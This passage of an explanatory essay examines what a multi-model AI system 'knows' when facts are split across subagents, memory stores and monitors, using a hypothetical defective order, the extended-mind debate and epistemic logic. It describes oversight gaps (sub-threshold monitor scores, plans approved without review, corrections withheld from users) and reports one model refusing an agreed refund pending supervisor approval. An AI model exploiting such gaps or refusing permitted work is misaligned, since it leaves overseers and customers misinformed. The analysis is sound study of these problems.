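# Attributing knowledge and responsibility to AI systems built from many models

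## How a system of many models divides work and information

A composite AI system is a group of language models, stored files and automatic checks that together carry out a task or give an answer. Many products that look like a single assistant are built this way. One model receives the request and divides it, other models work on the parts, files store notes between sessions, and a separate program scores the models' work. One model may have read that a product is unsafe while another, without that information, tells a customer that nothing is wrong. It is then unclear what the system knew, whether its statement was honest, and who should be held responsible for the result. Similar questions arise about groups of people. Philosophers have asked whether a committee can believe something that none of its members believes, and courts have had to decide what a company knows when each employee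 knows only part of the relevant information.

### The parts of a composite system

A component is any part of a system of many models, such as a running model, a memory store or a monitor. The central component is usually the orchestrator, the model that splits up the task and writes the final answer. The orchestrator gives each piece of the task to a subagent, a model run that it starts to do that piece. The orchestrator and a subagent may be the same model, but they have different contexts. A model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next output. A model works only from its context and what training stored in its weights, so two runs of the same model with different contexts can give opposite answers to the same factual question.

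Developers separate the contexts on purpose. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends using a subagent in its programming assistant Claude Code when a side task would fill the main conversation with search results, logs or files that nobody will consult again. The subagent reads all this in its own context and returns only a summary, so some loss of information on the way back to the orchestrator is part of the design. This keeps the main conversation shorter, which matters because a context has a maximum length, counted in tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word on average). Even below that maximum, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the quality of responses degrades as a conversation grows.

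A memory store is a set of files or a database that keeps information outside any model's context for later use. It helps only if something loads it. Claude Code, for example, keeps a file of notes from earlier sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever limit comes first, at the start of a new session. A monitor is a model or classifier that scores or flags what other components do. Claude Code's monitor checks actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which it blocked 89 percent of 1,053 dangerous commands. Most systems also store a trace, which records a run's messages, tool calls (a model's requests to search, open a file or run a program), retrieved documents and outputs. The trace is often the only place where all of this is together, and usually no model has it in context.

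A component "holds" a fact if text stating the fact is in its context or its files. Holding a fact in this sense may or may not amount to knowing it.

### One query, step by step

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a Claude Code session with illustrative token counts. The context holds 200,000 tokens, and nearly 8,000 are used before the user types anything, mostly for standing instructions and project notes. The user first asks for a fix to a login bug. The main model reads four source files itself, changes the code and runs the tests. The user then writes, "Use a subagent to research session timeout handling, then fix it".

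The main model now acts as orchestrator. It writes a 120-token task asking a subagent to research how this code handles session timeouts. The subagent starts with that task, its own short set of instructions, a copy of the project's conventions and a list of tools, about 3,800 tokens in all. It does not receive the conversation about the login fault or the main session's notes from earlier days. If the login repair revealed anything relevant to timeouts, only the orchestrator has that information, unless it included it in the task.

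The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back a 420-token report, about 7 percent of that length, along with a line giving its running time and token count. Based on this report, the orchestrator writes 1,200 tokens of analysis and repair, almost three times the report's length, without having opened the files itself. The user sees a notice that a subagent is working and then the result, but not the individual file reads.

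Later the user runs a compaction command, which replaces the conversation with a summary about 12 percent as long. The summary keeps the user's requests, the main technical ideas, important pieces of code, errors and their fixes, and unfinished tasks, but drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. Compaction doesn't affect the subagent's transcript, which Claude Code stores in a separate file that Anthropic deletes after 30 days by default. Until then, that file is the fullest record of what the timeout files contained, but no running model has it in its context.

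These numbers are illustrative, and 7 percent of the text may well contain everything that mattered. A good summary of a long log file can be one sentence. But the subagent has to decide what matters without the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator then has to judge the summary without seeing the subagent's context.

### What drops out, and where it stays

When an orchestrator delegates work to a subagent, background information is usually what gets lost. A heading in Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, part of the documentation for the agent program Hermes, reads "Subagents Know Nothing". Its example of a bad instruction is "Fix the error", sent to a subagent that has never seen the error. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build working AI agents, describes a more serious case. An orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce a tool that reviews contracts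 for compliance. Its instructions stated that attached files would arrive under the field name "file_data", but it left the name out when it passed the job to a coding subagent. The subagent wrote code that looked for "content", "data" or "b64", so the finished tool never read the contract it was supposed to review. Because the orchestrator had the right name in its context throughout, *AppSci-Bench* classes this as a hand-off loss, separate from cases in which the orchestrator never obtained the name or the subagent received it and still made an error.

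Information can also be lost when a subagent reports back to the orchestrator. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, describes an orchestrator that sends a subagent to the World Bank's website for figures on economic growth. The site's robots policy blocks the page, but the subagent does not report this, and the orchestrator keeps sending requests that are blocked for the same reason. Instructing subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains. An orchestrator can also reject correct information that it receives. In another of the study's traces, a subagent correctly gives 2016 as the publication year of the novel *A Gathering of Shadows*, and the orchestrator overrules it in favour of 2022. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) makes the same distinction in controlled tasks, separating information lost in communication from failures to select or use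 evidence that did arrive.

When several subagents report, the orchestrator also has to combine their findings. *Context Cartography* (2026), which rates how AI products manage context, finds no explicit mechanism for this in the subagent design it examines, where the reports sit side by side in the orchestrator's context. Each subagent has already decided what to leave out, and the user has no setting to control how much. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, calls combination by summary "lossy and uncalibrated". None of the methods it covers explicitly models how uncertain a subagent's claim is. A firm finding and a guess can therefore reach the orchestrator worded with equal confidence, while the evidence that would distinguish them stays in the subagents' transcripts.

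A single context can also lose information over time. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears the oldest tool results once a conversation passes a chosen length, on the reasoning that the model has already processed them. The model's remarks about a document then stay in the context after the document is gone. Summarising is less drastic, but what it drops is harder to predict. *Compaction overview* tells developers to write their own summarising instructions when the default summary drops something a later turn needs, which a developer may find out only at that later turn. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists what other researchers have found to be at risk in summaries, including instructions meant to apply for the rest of a session and commitments the agent should have kept. Long sessions are summarised repeatedly, so later summaries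 condense earlier ones, and the original text survives only in the trace, if at all.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a grader that evaluates an agent's output in a separate context, so that the agent's reasoning does not influence it. This independence is useful, but it also means the grader does not see doubts that appear only in the reasoning. The same announcement introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the memory stores between sessions, with or without a person's approval of the changes. Dreaming can find patterns that no single session contains, but the next session cannot load anything that dreaming has removed from a store.

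### What changed during 2026

In the simplest arrangement, subagents report only to an orchestrator. Claude Code worked this way in April 2026, when Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* stated that subagents could not talk to one another. By November, a subagent could message any other named agent in the session. It receives a list of those agents when it starts, but the list does not include agents named later. An experimental feature, off by default and described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, also lets workers write to each other's mailbox files and take jobs from a shared list. Workers can now share facts without going through the orchestrator, which helps them but leaves the orchestrator with less information about the work. When a worker on such a team submits a plan for approval, the software immediately approves it in the lead's session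 without the lead reviewing it. This matters for assigning responsibility because the record shows an approval even though no component has examined the plan.

Systems have also come to allow more levels of subagents. In May, OpenClaw, another agent program, did not let subagents start their own subagents by default, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*. By September the default allowed five levels, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* specifies that each level sees reports only from the level directly below. A fact found at the lowest level must therefore be included in five successive reports before the main agent can pass it to the user. Claude Code allows three levels below the main conversation and, in most sessions, 20 subagents at a time. Anthropic's hosted service for developers allows one level and at most 25 subagent threads, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent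 orchestration*. That service also lets a model write a program that runs many agents in phases and passes results from one to the next. The model that wrote the program need not see the intermediate results.

A fact can also remain in one part of the system because it arrives too late. OpenClaw's instructions tell the main agent to respond with a marker that sends nothing to the user if a subagent's report comes in after the main agent has given its final answer. This avoids an unnecessary message when the report is redundant. But if the report contradicts the answer, an agent that follows the instruction will have the correction without passing it on to the user.

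Two other changes reduce the information lost between an orchestrator and its subagents. Claude Code and OpenClaw now both offer a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far. This prevents most of the loss when the orchestrator delegates a task, but it makes the context longer, and OpenClaw advises developers to use forks sparingly. A fork doesn't reduce the loss when the subagent reports back, since it returns only its final result. Hermes prevents some of that loss. If a subagent starts a program in the background and never reads its output, the software attaches the end of that output to the report and marks it as unread, so the orchestrator receives it whether or not the subagent's summary mentions it. Hermes has no similar mechanism for a document that the subagent read but chose to leave out.

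### Order 402

A hypothetical example combines these losses. An equipment supplier uses a composite system to answer customers, and a customer asks whether order 402 has any known defects. The orchestrator sends one subagent to the safety-test records and another to the order records, then answers from their reports.

| Component | What it holds | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | Batch 17 failed its safety test | To the orchestrator: "tests complete, one exception logged" |
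| Subagent 2 | Order 402 contains batch 17 | To the orchestrator: "order 402 ready" |
| Orchestrator | The customer's question and the two reports | To the customer: "no known defects in order 402" |
| Memory store | A note that the supplier of batch 17 is under suspension | Nothing, because no component has read the note |
| Monitor | The exchange, which it scores 0.7 for risk | Nothing, because its alert threshold is 0.8 |

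Anyone with the first two facts can infer that order 402 contains goods that failed a safety test, but no component has both. The batch number that links them appears in neither report, so the orchestrator could not make the inference from its context, however well it reasoned. But its context did include the words "one exception logged", and it could have asked subagent 1 what the exception was. The trace contains both facts, and an engineer who read it the next day would quickly see the connection.

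A supplier's suspension would give a careful person a reason to check this batch again, though it does not show that the batch is defective. The monitor's output of 0.7 falls short of an alert only because somebody set the threshold at 0.8, and it does not show what the risk is.

Did the system know that order 402 contained a failed batch, when it held all the information but no part had combined it? Was "no known defects" an honest statement, when the component that wrote it had read nothing about a failed test but the system had? If the customer is harmed, which of these are responsible: the company that runs the system, the developer of the models, or the people who wrote the instructions and set the threshold?

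## When a single model or a memory store counts as knowing something

A component can hold a fact and still give an answer that takes no account of it. Whether the component knew the fact depends on what "know" means. People who write about language models use the word in at least four ways. They may mean that:

- text stating the fact is in the model's context;
- the model can produce the fact from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts;
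- the model would assert the fact if asked, and would act on it where it is relevant;
- the fact is in a store that the model could consult.

Each of these can be true when the others are not.

### Four ways to have a fact

Suppose a user mentions that pollen gives them hay fever, and later asks an assistant to choose a place for a spring picnic and write a packing list. The earlier message is still in the assistant's context, and the assistant will confirm the allergy if asked, but it doesn't account for pollen in its plan. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested 1,000 preferences of 50 fictional users in two separate sessions each, one with a direct question and one with a task in which the preference should have changed the answer. The best of the 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history in its context, acted on about two-thirds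 of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, acted on 16 percent. The models did worst on preferences about health and therapy. They could not have found these facts in their weights, because without the conversations they answered fewer than 3 percent of the direct questions correctly.

Direct questions also often failed to elicit preferences the user had only hinted at, for instance by mentioning a lot of sneezing in an email the assistant was polishing. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 49 percent of these preferences, compared with 99 percent of those users had stated outright. A model can therefore have all the relevant text in context and still not draw a fairly simple conclusion from it.

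A fact can also be stored only in a model's weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models passages from Wikipedia that broke off just before a name or date. If a model usually supplied the missing item, they counted the fact as encoded. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the 2,150 facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that models could not recall directly. By this definition, what a model knows depends partly on how much reasoning its developer allows, so the amount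 of reasoning needed to retrieve a fact is one possible test of whether the model knows it.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model's output never reveals. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with those from a small classifier that read its internal activations. In three small open models, the classifier did better by 40 percent on average, with gaps ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 9 percent of questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The classifier was trained on about 2,000 other questions with labelled answers, so its performance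 partly reflects that training. The result shows that the activations carried information about the answer, but the models did not use it when they wrote.

In the opposite case, a model asserts a truth without having any record of it. Calderon and colleagues found some facts that models could state after reasoning but had apparently not encoded. The models may have worked them out from other facts, or guessed. A simpler example is a system that tells every customer there are no known defects. When the order happens to be sound, the system asserts something true and acts accordingly, even though its context, weights and files contain nothing about that order. Few people would call this knowledge, because the system would say the same about a defective order. Epistemic logic likewise counts a fact as known only if it holds in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the real one.

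Finally, a fact can be in a memory store without affecting the model. *MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems, includes a fictional character, Amara, who writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The store contained that condition, but the search returned only that she wrote them during "certain visits to places". When asked whether she would write from a resort far from where she grew up, the model answered "Maybe", which was reasonable given what the search had returned, but the correct answer was no. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, separates the whole repository from the part retrieved at a given step, and in its formal description of an agent only the retrieved part affects the next action.

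In the case of order 402, subagent 1 had the failed safety test in its context and would probably have reported it if the orchestrator had asked. But it did not act on the fact where it mattered, writing only "one exception logged" in its report. The supplier's suspension was recorded only in a memory store. The orchestrator had neither fact in its context, but it could have questioned subagent 1 or opened the memory store. If being able to consult a source is enough for knowledge, the orchestrator knew both facts. By the same reasoning, a model with web search knows most of what anyone has published, so this criterion needs limits.

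### Otto's notebook

The best-known attempt to set such limits concerns people. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare two visitors to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes too. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

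1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. The belief was in her memory, ready for use.
2. What makes stored information a belief is the role it plays, above all in guiding action.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays that role for him. Together with his wish to see the exhibition, it explains why he walks to 53rd Street.
4. The fact that the entry is outside his body is not in itself a relevant difference.
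5. Therefore Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

The fourth premise relies on what Clark later called the parity principle, which holds that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily count it as such were it inside the head. Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same. Language models are routinely in this situation. Two runs of one model have identical weights, but they will send a customer's parcel to different places if their memory files give different addresses.

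A common objection to the third premise is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark replies in *Memento's Revenge* that one could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. In practice, both use the information without thinking about where it is. This reply works for a memory file that software loads at the start of each session, because the model never has to decide to look. It works less well for a database, where the trace may show a model reasoning that the answer is probably in the customer records and then searching them, as the objection describes.

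Clark and Chalmers thought that only some notebooks and computer files qualify, and they list four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically endorses what he reads, and he consciously endorsed it when he wrote it down. They were unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since a person might acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. Clark later concluded that a book in a home library would not qualify, and neither would a Google search on a phone, because people do not automatically accept what a search returns.

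The same conditions give different results for different kinds of AI memory:

| Condition | Memory file loaded at the start | Retrieval database | Unread note on batch 17's supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability and use | Met for the lines that the software loads | Met only if a search precedes every relevant answer | Not met: no component looked for it |
| Easy access | Met: the text is already in context | Varies with how well the query matches the entry | Doubtful: the file may be easy to open, but nothing directed a component to it |
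| Automatic endorsement | Usually met, though some models question where an entry came from | Often not met when old and new entries disagree | Untested, because no component has read it |
| Past endorsement | Met if the model wrote the entry after accepting it | Often not met, because other people or programs supplied the documents | Unknown without a record of who wrote it |

A loaded memory file comes closest to Otto's notebook. The supplier note resembles one of Clark and Chalmers's puzzle cases, in which they ask whether a person believes what is on a page before reading it. They don't give firm answers to all of these cases, but a note that plays no part in guiding action fails their main requirement. The orchestrator therefore did not know about the suspension in their sense, although somebody may still be at fault for not having it read the note.

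The past-endorsement condition is harder to apply when a memory file changes between sessions. A process like Anthropic's "dreaming" can reorganise entries, so the next session may load a sentence that no earlier session accepted in that form. Without the condition, the revised entry would count, but so would a false entry an attacker planted.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) provides some evidence on automatic endorsement. It tested agents on customer-service, IT and personal-assistant tasks that depended on facts from earlier sessions, some of which had since changed. A search by similarity of meaning often returned the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was current. GPT-4.1 mini acted on the current value in only 30 of the 55 episodes where the search returned it. That may slightly understate its use of memory, because the automatic scoring missed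 some values that the model had reformatted. Across three models and three kinds of task, agents using a fact store that overwrote old values succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time on changed facts, compared with 30 to 95 percent for similarity search. By the extended mind test, the design of a store therefore affects whether its contents count as beliefs, even when two stores contain the same current fact.

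Claude Opus 4.8 failed some of these tasks for a different reason. With the full record of earlier sessions in its context, it quoted the refund that a customer had agreed to but declined to pay it. It wrote that the figure "traces back only to my own confirmation messages", which repeated what the customer had said, and asked for a supervisor's approval. This comes from one small test, and Claude Sonnet 5 did not show the same pattern. Still, it suggests a problem with the condition that stored information be endorsed automatically. Otto can safely trust his notebook because only he writes in it. When a customer's claims can end up in a model's memory, automatic endorsement is a security weakness, and it would be odd to say that a model knows less because it checks where its records came from.

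### Does a connection make a store part of a mind?

Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* rejects the extended mind argument. It begins with a joke in which someone asks why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and the answer is that it was coupled to a mathematician. Adams and Aizawa argue that connecting a thing to a thinker, however closely, does not make it part of the thinker's mind, just as nerve cells are not part of the muscles they control. They call assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy. In their view, the debate needs an account of what makes a process cognitive. Theirs requires "non-derived" content, which is meaning that does not come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do only because English speakers use them that way, whereas his thoughts about trees or birds do not depend on any such agreement.

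Clark, in *Supersizing the Mind*, answers that nobody had argued from coupling alone. His criterion is whether the connection makes information available to guide behaviour in the way a belief does. *Cognitive Spread*, by Zed Adams (not Fred Adams, Aizawa's co-author) and Maher, defends the argument by setting out its structure. Otto's notebook interacts with the rest of the system as a memory would, so it does the same job as a memory. Memory is part of a cognitive system, so the notebook is too. Coupling is only one step in this argument, so the charge of fallacy fails.

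A bungee jumper and the cord form a tightly coupled system, but the cord takes no part in the jumper's thinking. Adams and Maher propose that thought spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it represents, which involves a kind of self-criticism. Many composite AI systems would do badly on this test. For example, if an agent receives a late report that contradicts its answer but follows an instruction to send nothing, the system fails to correct itself even though it could.

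Clark imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed text, which they can call up and read later. He argues that we would count those images as part of Martian memory, even though the words have only conventional meanings. A language model is rather like such a Martian, because its context and its files both consist of text. If the objection about content disqualifies a memory file because its words have only conventional meanings, it disqualifies the context too. The objection therefore gives no reason to say that a model knows a note when the note is in its context but not when it is in a file. The relevant difference is whether the text can affect the model's next output.

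Adams and Aizawa could accept this and conclude that the model knows nothing in either case. The extended mind argument cannot rule out that conclusion, because it starts from the premise that Inga has beliefs and is about how far such beliefs extend. Someone who denies that language models have beliefs can accept every step about Otto and still deny that a memory file contains beliefs.

### Embedded knowledge in training data

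Training data include a great deal about what can go wrong with products of every kind. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use this "embedded knowledge" in a model's weights to decide what its developer should have foreseen. A company that trains a model on documents about copyright or privacy, for example, could not later claim ignorance of the risks they describe. The aim is to establish constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a party that ought to have found something out. Mukherjee and Chang argue that training is "functionally a form of research" and compare the developer to a drug company, which cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its own clinical data predicted it. They leave the exact limits of the rule to the courts.

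Without tight limits, the proposal would give almost every developer constructive knowledge of almost every hazard described on the public internet, because training data for large models often include a substantial part of it. Foreseeability could then no longer separate careful developers from careless ones. A drug company designs its trials to learn about one product and employs people to study the results, but nobody at an AI company reads more than a tiny part of the training data.

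The data also contain errors and contradictions. If some pages call a chemical safe and others call it dangerous, a developer can hardly know both. Mukherjee and Chang restrict the rule to "known risks", but deciding which risks were known requires evidence from outside the training data. The rule could also encourage developers to reduce their liability by removing safety literature from the data, which would probably make the model worse at recognising hazards. And a fact in the data may not be retrievable from the model. Calderon and colleagues found that even facts a model has encoded cannot always be retrieved.

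Mukherjee and Chang cite two older principles that support a narrower rule. American product law treats a seller as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal, and holds a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert. If an expert should have known about a risk, the developer is answerable whether or not the risk appears in the training data. If neither an expert nor reasonable testing would have found it, a sentence somewhere in a huge collection of web pages should not make the developer answerable. The model can still matter as a means of testing. If asking it an obvious question about a planned product readily reveals a danger, the developer could have learned of that danger with very little effort.

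For order 402, such a question might have brought out the general risk that short reports leave out safety exceptions, but it could not have revealed that batch 17 failed its test, a private fact in the supplier's records. Mukherjee and Chang would also count risk scores and warnings that a system produces while it runs as evidence of what its developer could foresee. This part of their proposal is easier to defend, because such records, including the monitor's score of 0.7, concern a particular output and a person can look them up.

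## Group knowledge in epistemic logic

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has exact definitions of group knowledge, which build on a simple definition for one agent. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation in which the agent would have the same information as it has now. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, applies this definition to the switch of a bedside lamp. A switch in the off position knows that the lamp is dark. A switch in the on position knows that the lamp is lit only if the bulb can never burn out, because otherwise the switch could be on while the lamp is dark.

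In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi describe this kind of knowledge as external. Designers use it to reason about a system, and a component need not be able to report what it knows in this sense. The definition applies even to a switch, which nobody supposes has beliefs, so using it for language models avoids the dispute over whether they have beliefs. It concerns only what a component's information rules out, and one can take a running model's information to be its context.

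### Four kinds of group knowledge

Let Pᵢ be the set of situations that agent i cannot tell apart from the actual one. Kᵢφ means "agent i knows φ" and is true when φ holds in every situation in Pᵢ. The actual situation is always in Pᵢ, so an agent cannot know something false. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) extends this definition to groups in several ways. In the formulas below, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ∩ gives the situations that several sets have in common.

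| Notion | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Someone knows φ | Sφ = K₁φ ∨ K₂φ ∨ … ∨ Kₙφ | At least one member knows φ |
| Everyone knows φ | Eφ = K₁φ ∧ K₂φ ∧ … ∧ Kₙφ | Each member knows φ |
| Distributed knowledge of φ | Dφ: φ holds throughout P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ | The members' information, taken together, rules out every situation in which φ is false |
| Common knowledge of φ | Cφ = Eφ ∧ EEφ ∧ EEEφ ∧ … | Everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end |

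Common knowledge is the strongest of these. It implies that everyone knows φ, which implies that someone does, which implies that φ is distributed knowledge. These kinds of knowledge differ when each member has its own memory, but they are equivalent if all the members' information is in one shared memory, because then every member knows the same things.

Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about muddy children to show why common knowledge matters. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Both therefore know that at least one child is muddy. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves, and both keep answering no. If he first announces to them together that at least one child is muddy, both answer no to his first question and yes to his second. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no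 mud and answered yes at once. Both children already knew what their father announced, but now each knows that the other knows it. Telling them separately would not have helped. An orchestrator that copies the same fact into ten task descriptions is like a father who tells each child separately. All ten subagents know the fact, but none knows that the others do unless the descriptions mention it.

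### Order 402 as a model of four situations

The customer who asked about order 402 cares whether batch 17 failed its safety test and whether the order contains batch 17. Each could be true or false, so there are four possible situations, and situation 1 is the actual one.

| Situation | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Orchestrator | Both subagents' information combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Batch failed, order contains it | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
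| 2. Batch failed, order does not contain it | Possible | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| 3. Batch passed, order contains it | Ruled out | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| 4. Batch passed, order does not contain it | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

Subagent 1 has read the test result but not the contents of the order, so it has two situations left. Subagent 2 has read the contents but not the result, and it also has two left. The two reports leave the orchestrator with all four. For the subagents together,

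P₁ ∩ P₂ = {1, 2} ∩ {1, 3} = {1}.

Let φ be the statement that order 402 contains a batch that failed its test. φ is true in situation 1, so Dφ is true, meaning that φ is distributed knowledge. But each component's information leaves open at least one situation in which φ is false, so no component knows φ, and Sφ and Eφ are both false.

The subagents are even further from common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation reachable from the actual one through a chain of the members' uncertainties. Subagent 1 cannot rule out situation 2. Subagent 2 cannot rule out situation 3, and in situation 3 subagent 1 could not rule out situation 4. The subagents therefore have no common knowledge about the batch or the order, although each knows one of the two facts.

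The orchestrator's column in the table assumes that subagent 1 would also have written "one exception logged" about a missing signature. If subagent 1 wrote those words only when a batch had failed, the orchestrator would have known that some batch had failed, though not which one. What a message conveys depends on the rules its sender follows, so a fixed reporting rule can give an orchestrator more knowledge without making the report longer. Moses shows this dependence with a row of agents who each hold a number. The first agent has 75 and must print the largest number in the row. The second agent sends it the number 100. If every agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received from further along, the first agent can conclude that 100 is the largest. If the second agent only reports its own number, a later agent might still have 150.

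### Could the subagents have worked it out?

Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, call distributed knowledge "a kind of hypothetical knowledge". The members could learn φ by combining what they know, but they may never do so. Distributed knowledge can also be pictured as what an outsider would know with access to everything the members know. An engineer who reads the trace of order 402 is such an outsider, but the defect was distributed knowledge whether or not any engineer read the trace. Adding a member to a group never reduces its distributed knowledge, so a company could extend what its system "knows" in this sense by connecting an archive that no component ever opens.

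In the case of order 402, it would have been enough for subagent 1 to say that batch 17 failed and for subagent 2 to say that the order contains batch 17. The principle of full communication is the idea that members can always reach their distributed knowledge by talking. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer state it exactly in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*: if φ is distributed knowledge, then φ must follow from the statements that the individual members know. They also give a six-situation model in which the principle fails.

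Galimullin and Kuijer explain that the failure arises because agents can sometimes rule out situations they cannot describe. Suppose φ is false in only two situations, u and v. One agent can rule out u and the other can rule out v, so φ is distributed knowledge. But if every statement in their language has the same truth value in u as in v, neither agent can tell the other which one it has ruled out. Something like this might happen when information affects a model's internal activations but never its words, as with the hidden answers Gekhman and colleagues found.

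Van der Hoek and his co-authors also give a condition under which talking is always enough. The model must be finite, and for any two situations, some statement must be true in one and false in the other. If either requirement is not met, the principle can fail. The model of order 402 meets both, because it has four situations and any two differ with respect to the batch or the order.

This result doesn't limit how much the members say. Galimullin and Kuijer compare 12 definitions of distributed knowledge, which differ in whether agents share statements or information outside language, how many statements they share, whether they take turns, and whether one member or all must learn the fact. If each agent shares a single statement, turn-taking makes no difference, and whenever one member can learn the fact, all of them can. But that statement can be any length. A subagent writing a short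 report must choose which facts to include without knowing what the others have found, and subagent 1 chose wrongly. Experiments are needed to measure how often current models combine such facts.

### What changes when a group shares everything

Some distributed knowledge disappears when the members talk. An example is the statement "order 402 contains a failed batch, and subagent 2 does not know it". The subagents' combined information leaves open only situation 1, where the statement is true, so it is distributed knowledge. The statement becomes false once subagent 1 tells subagent 2 about the failed test. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) uses statements of this form to correct a common description of distributed knowledge as what members would know after talking, when it actually concerns what was true before anyone spoke.

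To describe what is true afterwards, Ågotnes and Wáng define an update in which a group shares everything. Each member's set of possible situations becomes the intersection of all the members' sets. They write Rφ for "φ is true after the group has shared everything", and prove that

RKᵢφ ↔ DRφ for every member i.

Sharing does not change a plain fact about the world, such as the contents of an order, so Rφ is equivalent to φ when φ is such a fact. The formula then simplifies to RKᵢφ ↔ Dφ, so after full sharing each member knows exactly those plain facts that were distributed knowledge before. If every agent in the model takes part, these facts also become common knowledge. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (2026) builds on this logic, in which one can translate any statement about the result of sharing into a statement about distributed knowledge before it, if the original statement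 does not mention common knowledge.

Ågotnes and Wáng assume that agents outside the group know that the sharing takes place but not what the group learns from it, as when people see that a meeting is being held behind a closed door. Suppose the two subagents share everything they know, and the orchestrator sees only that they have done so. The orchestrator still considers four situations possible, but in each of them the subagents know whether the order contained a failed batch. The orchestrator therefore knows that they have the answer, so it has a good reason to ask them.

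The order of exchanges matters too. If a subagent reports to the orchestrator before its own subagent has reported to it, the lower subagent's findings do not reach the orchestrator, even though each neighbouring pair has shared everything it had at the time. In a system with five levels of subagents, full sharing at every level brings all the findings to the orchestrator only if it proceeds from the bottom level up.

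### Questions that a group shares

Any set of agents has distributed knowledge, even the people who happen to be in New York City now, though many philosophers would deny that those people form a group that can know things. *Epistemic Issues and Group Knowledge* (Boddy 2014), an Amsterdam thesis that draws on joint work with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, proposes a narrower notion, collective knowledge. Like the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote's account of groups, it ties knowledge to questions. A question groups the possible situations by their answer, and agents can learn only the answers to questions they have. For example, "Does order 402 contain a failed batch?" separates situation 1 from the other three.

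A group has collective knowledge of φ if φ follows from distributed knowledge that answers questions all the members share. The members must also regard one another as sources. In Boddy's example, Jane and Chris are both interested in the television series *Twin Peaks*. Chris has read a biography of its director, but Jane does not trust him on the subject, so the two do not form a group that can know things about the series. An orchestrator that routinely overrules its subagents might likewise not form such a group with them.

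If a subagent's questions are only those in its task, subagent 1 had a question about test results and subagent 2 had one about the contents of an order. Neither had the customer's question, so the system had no collective knowledge of the defect. Passing it to both subagents would have removed this obstacle. But Boddy's notion of a question is broader and covers the distinctions that an agent can make or is willing to make. Any capable language model can distinguish a defective order from a sound one, so on this reading the subagents shared the question from the start, and collective knowledge hardly differs from distributed knowledge.

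The narrower reading suits composite systems better because it takes account of whether their designers gave the components a common purpose. Under this reading, an unread archive adds nothing to what a system knows. Adding a component that has no question about defects can reduce the group's collective knowledge, because the members then no longer all share that question.

### Perfect reasoning, false records and faulty components

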